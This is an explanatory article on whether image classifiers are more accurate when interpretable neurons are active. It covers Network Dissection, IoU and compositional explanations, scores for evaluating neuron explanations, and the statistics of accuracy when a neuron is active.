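# Are interpretable neurons more reliable when active? Evidence from image classifiers

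## What it means for a neuron to be interpretable and for a classifier to be reliable

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "kitchen". Most current ones are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic. A training program adjusts the constants in the chain until the network labels most of a large set of labelled photographs correctly. The small units in the chain are called neurons. People can describe some of them in a word or two ("responds to beds") but can find no good description for others. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used a correlation across neurons to test whether a classifier is right more often on inputs that activate the describable neurons.

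The question matters because people who audit classifiers often inspect the neurons they can describe and trust what they find. If a classifier makes most of its mistakes when other neurons are active, the audit misses the neurons that most need checking.

### From pixels to an activation

The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the previous set. A neuron is one unit in one layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a constant called a weight, adds up the products and, in most image networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

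*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, gives a toy example. A neuron receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and has weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its weighted sum for the same inputs is about −3.02, so its activation is zero. The weights stay the same after training, while the activation varies from image to image.

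Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers. A neuron in such a layer applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of numbers that are high where some pattern appears and low elsewhere. Feucht and Bau mention that some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position in it. In the more common usage, a neuron (or unit) is the whole channel and has an activation at each position. A neuron is active when its activation exceeds a stated threshold.

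One example is the scene classifier that Mu and Andreas studied. It is a ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, trained on photographs from Places365, which fall into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 neurons. For ten of them, "bed" is the best one-word description Mu and Andreas could find. We will call one of these the bed neuron.

The network's training labels name only scenes, but *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) explains why neurons that respond to objects such as beds might still arise. Objects largely define scenes. The important parts of a bedroom are the bed, a side table, a lamp and a cabinet, along with the walls, floor and ceiling, so a neuron that responds to beds can help a network recognise bedrooms.

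### From activations to a label

In this kind of network very little arithmetic separates the last convolutional layer from the answer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set out the steps. First the network averages each neuron's map over all positions, which leaves one number $F_k$ for neuron $k$. Each pairing of a neuron with a class $c$ has its own last-layer weight $w_k^c$, and the score of the class is the weighted sum

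$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k .$$

The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A final step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}$, which people usually read as probabilities. (Many networks also add a constant to each score. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made almost no difference.)

Here is an invented case with three neurons and three classes.

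| | Averaged activation | Weight for bedroom | Weight for hotel room | Weight for kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed neuron | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Lamp neuron | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Stove neuron | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Class score** | | **2.2** | **2.6** | **−1.0** |

Softmax gives hotel room 59%, bedroom 39% and kitchen 2%. The bed neuron adds 2.0 to the bedroom score, adds 1.8 to the hotel room score and subtracts 1.0 from the kitchen score. This practically rules out kitchen but hardly separates bedroom from hotel room, so the lamp neuron determines which of those two scores higher. If the photograph shows somebody's bedroom, the classifier is wrong, even though the bed neuron responded to a real bed.

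A last-layer weight is therefore a natural measure of what a neuron contributes to a class, and Mu and Andreas use it that way. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, multiply the weight by the neuron's mean activation over the images that the network assigns to the class. This matters because a neuron with a large weight for "bedroom" contributes almost nothing if it is rarely active on the images that the network classifies as bedrooms.

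Not every network allows this reading. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) worked with VGG-16, which has three more layers after its last convolutional layer. So no single number connects a bed neuron to "bedroom", and researchers have to find the neuron's contribution by experiment.

### Neurons that people can and cannot describe

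A neuron is interpretable to the extent that some description in human terms matches what activates it. Researchers usually score this match by intersection over union (IoU), which measures the overlap between where the neuron is active and where the described thing appears.

A neuron might score low on interpretability because it responds to several things at once, or because it responds very consistently to something people have no word for, such as a particular arrangement of edges and textures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, allows for concepts that have no natural human description.

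A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether cats and cars share some subtle visual property that would explain this, but concluded that the neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. They tentatively explain this by suggesting that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, still call polysemanticity a major obstacle to understanding what networks learn. Their method for splitting such neurons assumes that when two unrelated things activate the same neuron, they do so through different neurons in the previous layer.

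This could hurt accuracy because the last layer gives each neuron only one weight per class. Mu and Andreas list a neuron in their scene classifier, unit 24, that responds to beds, fireplaces and other things. A fireplace changes the "bedroom" score through this unit by exactly as much as a bed that produces the same averaged activation, so the classifier has to use other neurons to tell them apart.

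Spurious features are a separate problem. Singla and Feizi call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object that defines a class, and spurious if it tends to appear alongside the object without being part of it. For example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a classifier can do well by responding to the grass, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule like this a "shortcut", meaning that it does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

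A neuron that responded to all grass and to nothing else would be fully interpretable, because interpretability concerns how well a neuron matches a concept. It would still be spurious for the class "cow", because spuriousness depends on how the concept relates to the class. In a scene classifier with a class for pastures, the same neuron would detect a core feature. Singla and Feizi therefore label a neuron "core" or "spurious" only for a given class.

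### Three meanings of "reliable"

Suppose somebody calls the bed neuron reliable. They could mean that the classifier tends to be right when the neuron is active. To check, one collects the test images on which the neuron is active and counts the share that the whole classifier labels correctly:

$$\text{accuracy when active} = P(\text{predicted class} = \text{true class} \mid \text{neuron active}).$$

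Mu and Andreas measured a neuron's accuracy when active, and the main question is about this quantity. It is the classifier's accuracy on the images that activate the neuron. The bed neuron supplies one of the 512 terms in each class score, but its accuracy when active could be high even if all its last-layer weights were zero.

They could also mean that the neuron is a good detector, active when a bed is present and inactive when none is. Bau and colleagues tested this with unit 150 of their scene classifier, which responds to airplanes. They tried to separate airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a collection of object photographs the network was not trained on, using only a threshold on the neuron's highest activation in each image. The test did not measure whether the classifier named the scene correctly.

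A neuron can easily be a good detector even if the classifier's accuracy is poor when the neuron is active. MIT CSAIL's list of scene categories for its SUN image collection, from which the Places categories derive, has separate entries for bedroom, bedchamber, child's room, dorm room and hotel room. A flawless bed neuron would be active on exactly the images where the classifier has to choose between these near-identical classes. Conversely, a neuron that responded to sofas as well as beds would be a poor bed detector, but the classifier's accuracy when that neuron is active might be excellent if living rooms are easy to classify.

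Finally, they could mean that the neuron's contribution still helps on unusual images. In a photo of a bed in a furniture showroom, for example, a bed neuron is correctly active, but its contribution raises the score for "bedroom", which is the wrong answer. Ordinary testing tends to miss this because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, the training and test sets usually come from randomly splitting one collection of images, so the same things accompany a class in both. Accuracy on such a test set, including accuracy when active, can therefore be high even if the classifier depends on a shortcut.

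These meanings are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. Showing that a neuron detects beds does not establish that the classifier is reliable when it answers "bedroom". Even if the classifier is usually right when that neuron is active, it may not be on photographs taken next year in a different place.

### Why the answer is not obvious

If objects define scenes, an interpretable neuron that responds to one kind of object gives clearer evidence about the scene than a neuron that responds to both beds and fireplaces. A classifier should therefore make more mistakes when it depends on the second kind of neuron.

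The opposing argument is that a neuron may be easy to describe because it computes something simple, and simple rules are often shortcuts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when networks favour such rules. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a rule $p$ and $N$ training images, the part of the total length that depends on the rule is

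$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to write the rule down and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per image that one pays because the rule predicts imperfectly. To take invented numbers, let a grass rule for cows cost 100 bits to write down and 0.3 extra bits per image, and let a rule based on the animal's shape cost 1,000 bits and 0.1 per image. The grass rule gives the shorter total below 4,500 images, and the shape rule above that. With too little data, then, the theory predicts that a network will settle on the shortcut.

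The same theory also covers cases that point the other way, where the spurious rule is more complicated than the intended one. Marty and colleagues consider images that carry small watermarks, with a different set of patterns for each source of images. A network has to memorise these patterns to exploit the watermarks, so a preference for simplicity keeps it on the intended rule until the training set is very large.

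A neuron that people can easily describe does not necessarily follow a rule that is simple in this sense. "Bed" and "grass" are both one-word descriptions, but recognizing bunk beds, cots and four-posters from any angle takes many layers of computation, while a patch of green texture may be nearly enough to detect grass. The suspicion about describable neurons applies only when a short description goes with a simple computation. How often that happens probably depends on the task and on the list of concepts researchers use to describe neurons.

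Interpretability may also make no difference to accuracy. The last layer adds up hundreds of contributions, so a neuron that responds to both beds and fireplaces does little harm if another neuron responds to fireplaces alone and has a negative weight for "bedroom".

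## Scoring how well a neuron can be explained

Testing whether a classifier does better when its describable neurons are active requires a score for how well a description fits each neuron. The best-known way to compute one is Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. Mu and Andreas based their own score on it.

### Matching a neuron to one concept

Network Dissection needs a probing dataset in which people have marked what each pixel shows. Mu and Andreas used part of Broden, a collection of annotated images. This part has 1,105 concepts (scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours), and a single pixel can have several of them, such as "bedroom", "bed" and "white". The procedure has four steps for each neuron.

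1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation map. The map is coarser than the image, so enlarge it to the image's size by interpolating between neighbouring values. Researchers call this upsampling.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. The neuron is active wherever its activation exceeds this threshold.
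3. For each concept, compare the positions where the neuron is active with the positions that people marked with the concept, and compute the IoU.
4. Label the neuron with the concept that has the highest IoU. That IoU is the neuron's score.

If $A$ is the set of positions where the neuron is active and $C$ is the set of positions marked with the concept, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|} .$$

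The score is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The counts cover the whole dataset, so a neuron gets one IoU per concept rather than one per image.

As an invented example, suppose the whole dataset is a single bedroom photograph of 4 × 4 pixels. Each cell below gives the neuron's activation after upsampling, along with the object at that position if there is one. Let the threshold be 3.5, which makes the neuron active at the five positions in bold. (That is far more than 0.5%, but the arithmetic is the same.)

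| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | **5** pillow | **6** pillow | 2 |
| 1 | **6** bed | **7** bed | **4** bed |
| 0 | 2 bed | 3 bed | 1 bed |

"Bed" covers six positions, and the neuron is active at three of them. The union has 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 positions, so the IoU is 3/8, or 0.375. "Pillow" covers two positions, both active, so its IoU is 2/5, or 0.40. The scene concept "bedroom" covers all sixteen positions, so its IoU is 5/16, or about 0.31. Network Dissection would therefore label this neuron "pillow", although three of its five active positions show the bed.

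Real scores are much lower. The average in Mu and Andreas's scene classifier was 0.059, and by convention a neuron counts as a detector of its concept if the IoU is above 0.04. Scores are low partly because each neuron is active at exactly 0.5% of positions. A concept that covers 5% of positions therefore cannot score above 0.1, even if the neuron is active only where the concept is present.

### Describing a neuron with a formula

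In the example, "bed OR pillow" covers eight positions, including all five active ones, so its IoU is 5/8, or 0.625. Mu and Andreas search for formulas like this, which combine concepts from the list using AND, OR and NOT. NOT helps narrow a concept that is too broad. For instance, unit 483 of their classifier gets the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

There are too many possible formulas to score them all. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) estimates that an exhaustive search would take about 400 million hours. Mu and Andreas instead used beam search with a width of 10. It begins with the ten single concepts with the highest IoU. It then combines each of these with every concept on the list, scores the results, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length.

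With formulas of up to ten concepts, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Longer formulas added little. Some increase was certain, because the one-word labels remain available when the search allows longer formulas. Some of it could also be luck, since a search over so many candidates may find a formula that happens to fit these images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recommends scoring an explanation on images that were not used to find it.

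The longer formula is clearly better for unit 106. Network Dissection labels the unit "bullring", the best match among the single concepts on its list, with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula has an IoU of 0.17. It covers bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit responds to sports grounds in general.

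A formula with a high score can still be a list of unrelated things. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 69% responded to some meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas made of clearly related concepts, such as several kinds of tower, and 10 had formulas that narrowed a concept, such as water that is not blue. The other 28 had formulas that look arbitrary until one sees the images. For example, the neuron described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The 69% figure is therefore somewhat uncertain, because someone who failed to spot the rails would have called that neuron polysemantic.

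Beam search can also miss the best formula, since it never returns to a combination it has dropped. La Rosa and Gilpin wrote the first algorithm that is certain to find the best formula. For each unfinished formula, it computes upper and lower limits on the IoU that adding more concepts could produce, so it can safely discard every formula whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far. On Broden, the algorithm took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

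A beam search of width 5 found a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of neurons in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet (an older, simpler network) and 39% in a DenseNet-161. Among the ResNet neurons where the formulas differed, though, the mean IoU was only slightly lower with beam search (0.073) than at the optimum (0.077). So beam search hardly distorts a ranking of neurons by IoU, at least in a ResNet-18.

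The wording of a formula is less reliable. In one case, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, although the dataset contains none. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but doesn't suggest this.

### Testing the scores themselves

IoU is one of many scores in use, and different scores can favour different explanations of the same neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores. They illustrate the need for these tests with an example in which a neuron is active on pets and the probing dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

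| Explanation | Share of activating images that fit the explanation | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" fits every image that activates the neuron, so a person who looked only at those images would rate it as highly as "pet". Somebody who looked only at pictures of dogs would find that they all activate the neuron, and would be content with "dog". Only IoU singles out the right answer. (Most researchers call the share of activating images that fit the explanation its precision, and we will do the same. Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall, because they treat the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron will be active.)

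Their two sanity checks generalise this example. One deletes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds labels to random images until the concept has twice as many, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated ideal neurons. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

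Five scores passed:

- IoU
- the F1-score, which combines the two shares in the table and always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU
- AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between the two shares over all possible thresholds
- the Pearson correlation between concept labels and activations
- the cosine similarity between concept labels and activations

Precision on highly activating images failed completely, because adding false labels never lowered it for any neuron. A false label raises precision if the image activates the neuron and has no effect otherwise. Yet researchers measure this precision when they show people a neuron's top images and ask whether the description fits. Mixing the top images with an equal number of random ones does not fix the problem. Correlation, which otherwise passed easily, failed the test for overly broad concepts when Oikarinen and colleagues computed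 it on such a mixture.

Passing is a minimum requirement. They also tested the scores on neurons whose correct explanation is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, with 1 as the perfect result. Correlation reached 0.88 and IoU 0.81. They suspect that IoU loses information because it treats a neuron as either active or inactive.

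### Predicting the activation

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that keeping only the top 0.5% of activations leaves out most of a neuron's effect on the classifier's output. They set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the output changed on each image. The 2% of images that most strongly activated a neuron accounted for only about 10% of its total effect.

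Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts that should predict its activation on any image. One of their neurons gets 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled and several further terms. It activates most strongly on snow scenes and more weakly on dogs and similar animals, so a description of its top images alone would miss the animals. To find the weights, they use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase matches an image, and fit a sum of at most ten concepts to the neuron's activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on new images, with a different SigLIP model making the predictions.

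On a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the kind of scene classifier that Mu and Andreas studied, linear explanations reached an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for Network Dissection's labels. The comparison is a little unfair because a sum of several concepts can fit a neuron's activations more flexibly than a single word can. A stricter test shows that even linear explanations leave out much of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's activations in a ResNet-50 with the predicted ones and checked how well this preserved the classifier's behaviour. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average activation, linear explanations scored 0.07 and Network Dissection 0.02.

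Using people instead of SigLIP is possible but expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues wanted to estimate the correlation by asking raters whether a concept was present in images from the neuron's whole range. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per explanation. Mistakes were an even bigger obstacle, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appeared in 10 of 1,000 images, raters would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

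The researchers chose the most informative images for rating and combined the raters' answers with SigLIP's estimates, which cut the cost to 72 cents per explanation. They then compared five ways of producing short explanations for 100 neurons in each of two networks. Linear explanations limited to a single concept scored highest, with an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods that use large language models to write richer descriptions scored only about 0.12. The researchers guess that these methods concentrate on the top images and so produce overly specific descriptions.

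### Asking people to predict without words

All of these scores need a verbal description of the neuron, but Borowski and colleagues devised a test that doesn't. A participant sees some images that activate a neuron strongly and some that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it more. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 answers to such questions. They also tried to predict which neurons people would find easy, but neither how sharply a neuron's activation map peaked nor how rarely the neuron was active made a meaningful difference.

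The answers covered only 767 neurons and cost at least $12,000. To avoid this expense, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program, which uses a model of how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q, E^+)$ be the average similarity of a new image $q$ to the strongly activating examples, and $s(q, E^-)$ its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The difference $\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$ is large if the image resembles the strong examples more. For a pair with a strongly activating image $q^+$ and a weakly activating image $q^-$, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

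$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that they fitted to a small part of the human data. The average of $p$ over 20 pairs is the neuron's Machine Interpretability Score.

Across neurons, this score correlates at 0.80 with the human results. Since each human result is a noisy average over about 30 people, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to choose untested neurons, and new participants did well on the high-scoring neurons and poorly on the low-scoring ones.

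The program is thus a good substitute for the human test, but it has the same limits. The images all come from the extremes of a neuron's range, so a high score doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the activations in between. The test also measures something different from IoU. It doesn't require a word for what the neuron detects, so the vertical-rails neuron might do very well on it.

### How often the label is true

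A bed neuron's IoU doesn't determine how likely it is that a bed is present when the neuron is active, because that also depends on how common beds are. Consider a neuron with the average one-word IoU of 0.059. If its concept covers 0.5% of positions, the label is true at only 11% of the positions where the neuron is active, but if the concept covers 5%, the label is true at 61% of them.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured false activations directly. They studied 64 labelled neurons in a scene classifier. The labels came from an automated search through about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. For each label, they collected images from Google and counted how many images without the labelled thing activated the neuron. The neuron for "central reservation", the strip that divides a highway, activated at least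 slightly on 96% of pictures of central reservations, but also on 85% of the other pictures. It exceeded 40% of its maximum activation on only 20% of the other pictures.

Dalal and colleagues call this rate of false activation the label's error margin. For the "buffet" neuron, it is 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of the neuron's maximum. This is the probability that the neuron is active when there is no buffet. The probability that the label is wrong when the neuron is active also depends on how common buffets are, so the margin does not support their interpretation that "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases where the neuron exceeds the threshold.

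For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show a buffet. At most 84 of those (84%) activate the neuron, as do about 1,225 (12.4%) of the other 9,900. So when the neuron is active, the photograph shows a buffet at most 6% of the time. If half of the photographs showed buffets, the figure could be as high as 87%. The margins also vary between collections of images. On photographs from ADE20K, the buffet neuron's margin was 25.8%, about twice the 12.4% above.

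Requiring several neurons to be active together reduces false positives. Three neurons in this classifier have the label "skyscraper". Each activates at least slightly on 50% to 70% of pictures without skyscrapers, but all three do so together on only 29% of them. All three still activate together on 95% of skyscraper pictures.

Only a minority of labels are that good. Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, repeated the labelling on five sets of scenes and could confirm labels for only 7 to 19 of 64 neurons per set. A neuron labelled "mountain" was active on 99% of mountain pictures and 23% of others. A neuron labelled "counter and bulletin board" was active on 97.5% of matching pictures and 96.9% of others, so its activation was practically no evidence that a picture matched the label.

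*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) raises a similar objection to the work of Zhou and colleagues, who had reported that object detectors emerge inside scene classifiers. Zhou and colleagues called a neuron an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. One of the AlexNet neurons that Gale and colleagues examined meets this criterion, because 59 of its top 60 images show Monarch butterflies. But those 59 are only 5% of the dataset's 1,241 Monarch images, 72 of which do not activate the neuron at all. If one lowers the activation threshold to the point that best separates Monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above it show something else.

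The 99% makes the neuron look less informative than it is. Only about one image in 580 shows a Monarch, so even a small rate of false activation produces far more false alarms than hits. At that threshold, the share of Monarch images that activate the neuron is 82 percentage points higher than the share of other images that do. The neuron clearly carries information about Monarchs, but it is far too unreliable for anyone to conclude from its activation that an image shows one.

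Gale and colleagues also examined the neurons with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks, and none met the 75% standard. This is weaker evidence against IoU, because each photograph in their dataset has only one label, and a street scene with a bus in it may be labelled as something else. They acknowledge that how selective an "object detector" has to be is partly a matter of terminology. But the term suggests a neuron that is active for most buses and little else, and they found no such neuron in the hidden layers they studied, so it is safer to say that a neuron responds more to buses than to most things.

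Another way to test a label is to generate pictures of it and check whether they activate the neuron. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. For a ResNet-50, pictures of Network Dissection's labels activated the right neuron about 45% of the time, compared with about 86% for labels from their own method. Much of that advantage arises because their method discards labels that fail this same test. The test also cannot detect a label that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to pets in general but is labelled "dog", pictures of dogs will still activate it.

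### Choosing a score

If pixel labels are available, the IoU of the best formula is a sensible score to compare with the classifier's accuracy. It passes both sanity checks. Unlike correlation, it also uses a threshold that can define when the neuron is active, so the explanation and the accuracy refer to the same activations. Correlation is better for describing everything a neuron does. Anyone who wants to use a neuron's label to interpret a single image needs the label's precision, measured on images where the concept is about as common as it will be in use.

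A low score on any measure that relies on a concept list may only mean that the list lacks the right word. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues first compared methods automatically on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Network Dissection's labels had an average correlation of 0.12 with the neurons' activations, and Mu and Andreas's formulas had 0.14. Single concepts chosen by the linear method, which draws on thousands of additional nouns, reached 0.24. The researchers think the Broden-based methods did badly because Broden lacks the animal species that many ImageNet neurons respond to. Broden should suit a scene classifier better, but the vertical-rails neuron shows that it has gaps there too. A low-scoring neuron is therefore worth checking against the images that activate it and a longer list of concepts before calling it uninterpretable.

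## Measuring accuracy on the images that activate a neuron

Correlating interpretability with accuracy requires two numbers for each neuron. The first can be the IoU of its best formula. The second is its accuracy when active, $A_n$, which is the classifier's accuracy on the images that activate neuron $n$. Because $A_n$ measures the whole classifier, a neuron can have a low $A_n$ without having caused any of the mistakes. Two neurons that are active on exactly the same images have the same $A_n$, even if one raises the score of the right class and the other lowers it. A single mistake also counts against many neurons. If each of the 512 neurons in a layer is active on 5% of the images, the average image activates about 26 of them, and a wrong answer on that image lowers $A_n$ for all 26.

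### Lift and its margin of error

Suppose a classifier labels 5,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, so its overall accuracy is 55%. One neuron is active on 500 of the 10,000 images, and the classifier labels 340 of those correctly, so its accuracy when the neuron is active is 340/500, or 68%. The neuron's lift is this accuracy minus the overall accuracy, or 13 percentage points.

Using lift instead of raw accuracy makes no difference when comparing neurons within one network, because subtracting the same 55% from every neuron's accuracy leaves their order and correlations unchanged. Lift matters when comparing networks or test sets, since 68% would be a poor result for a classifier that is right 80% of the time overall. Even a large lift may only mean that the images that activate the neuron come from easy classes, and ruling that out takes a separate adjustment.

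The 500 images are a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different figure. If $m$ images activate the neuron, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A_n(1-A_n)}{m}} .$$

For this neuron it is $1.96\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.32 / 500}$, or about 4 points. The true figure is therefore probably between 64% and 72%, and the lift is clearly positive. (The overall accuracy adds very little uncertainty, because its own margin on 10,000 images is only 1 point.)

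If a neuron is active on only 40 images and the classifier gets 27 of them right, its accuracy when active is 67.5%. That is almost the same as before, but the margin is about 14.5 points, so the plausible range is 53% to 82%. This range includes 55%, so the neuron may have no lift. Halving a margin takes four times as many images.

Small samples are especially misleading when someone looks for the best or worst neurons in a layer. If 512 neurons each had a true accuracy of 55% when active, and each was active on its own random set of 40 images, the highest measured accuracy would be around 79% by luck alone. With 500 images per neuron, it would be around 62%.

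Requiring a minimum number of active inputs limits this problem. Alongside their scene classifier, Mu and Andreas studied a language model that reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Many of its neurons are almost never active, so they analysed only those that were active on at least 500 of 10,000 sentence pairs. This minimum also keeps the margin of error for each analysed neuron below about 4.4 percentage points.

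### From active positions to active images

In the language model, each neuron outputs one number per pair of sentences, so it is clear which pairs activate it. A neuron in a convolutional layer outputs a map of values for each image, and Network Dissection's threshold applies to positions in that map. Researchers still have to decide how many positions must be active for the image to count as activating the neuron.

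The simplest rule counts an image as active if the neuron is active in at least one position. The number of active images then depends on how the active positions are spread across images. The share of all positions that are active equals the share of images that are active, multiplied by the average share of the area that is active in those images. Network Dissection fixes the share of positions at 0.5%, so if a tenth of an active image's area is active on average, 0.005/0.1 = 5% of images are active. Here are the results for other areas, with the margin of error if accuracy on active images is 68%.

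| Average active area in an active image | Share of images that are active | Active images out of 10,000 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 2,500 | 1.8 points |
| 10% | 5% | 500 | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 1% | 100 | 9.1 points |

The same threshold can therefore give two neurons very different numbers of active images. A neuron that responds to small objects, such as lamps, tends to have many, while one that responds to something that fills the frame, such as a corridor, tends to have few. The figure for the corridor neuron is much less certain, even though both neurons are active at exactly 0.5% of positions.

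The one-position rule also doesn't account for the fact that the scene classifier's last layer receives only the map's average. For a photograph of the usual 224 × 224 pixels, a ResNet-18's last map has 7 × 7 positions. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 at one position in a photograph and zero at the other 48, so the average is about 0.2. In another photograph, its activation is 3 at every position. With a threshold of 4, only the first photograph counts as active, although the neuron contributes about 15 times as much to every class score in the second.

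Another option is to average each map and then set a threshold on the averages, much as Oikarinen and Weng did to rank images by how strongly each activates a neuron. This matches the classifier's computation more closely, but the active images no longer correspond to the active positions used to compute the neuron's IoU.

It is unclear which rule Mu and Andreas used. They define their measure as the model's accuracy on inputs where the neuron's mask equals 1. In their notation for images, an input is a single position, but the classifier labels whole photographs. Taken literally, the definition would count a photograph once for every active position, so photographs with larger active areas would weigh more. Suppose a neuron is active over 40% of a photograph that the classifier gets right and over 10% of one that it gets wrong. The classifier's accuracy when the neuron is active is then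 50% counting by photograph and 80% counting by position.

They may well have counted photographs, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives a rule. The slides for Mu's talk repeat the definition and also give no rule. The README for their code mentions only that the vision part extends an existing implementation of Network Dissection. One reviewer complained that the paper's account of the results was too short to give adequate detail.

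Mu and Andreas also do not say which images they scored. They could have used the probing images from ADE20K, but they would have had to match that collection's scene names to the classifier's 365 classes. They could also have used Places365 photographs, which are already labeled with those classes. The choice affects the accuracies because a classifier usually does worse on a collection it was not trained on. Anyone who repeats the measurement should state both the rule and the images.

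### Choosing the threshold

In a network that replaces negative totals with zero, zero is a natural threshold, because a neuron at zero contributes nothing to the next layer. Mu and Andreas used this threshold for their language model, but it works badly for convolutional layers, where most neurons are slightly active somewhere in most photographs. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco studied the same kind of scene classifier as Mu and Andreas in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) and found weak activations in nearly every image.

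A neuron that is active on nearly every image cannot have much lift. If $s$ is the share of images that activate the neuron, then

$$\text{lift} = (1 - s) \times (\text{accuracy when active} - \text{accuracy when inactive}) .$$

In the example with 500 active images, the classifier gets 5,160 of the other 9,500 right, or 54.3%. The difference in accuracy between active and inactive images is 13.7 points and $s$ is 0.05, which gives the lift of 13 points. For a neuron active on 95% of images, the same difference would give a lift of only 0.7 points.

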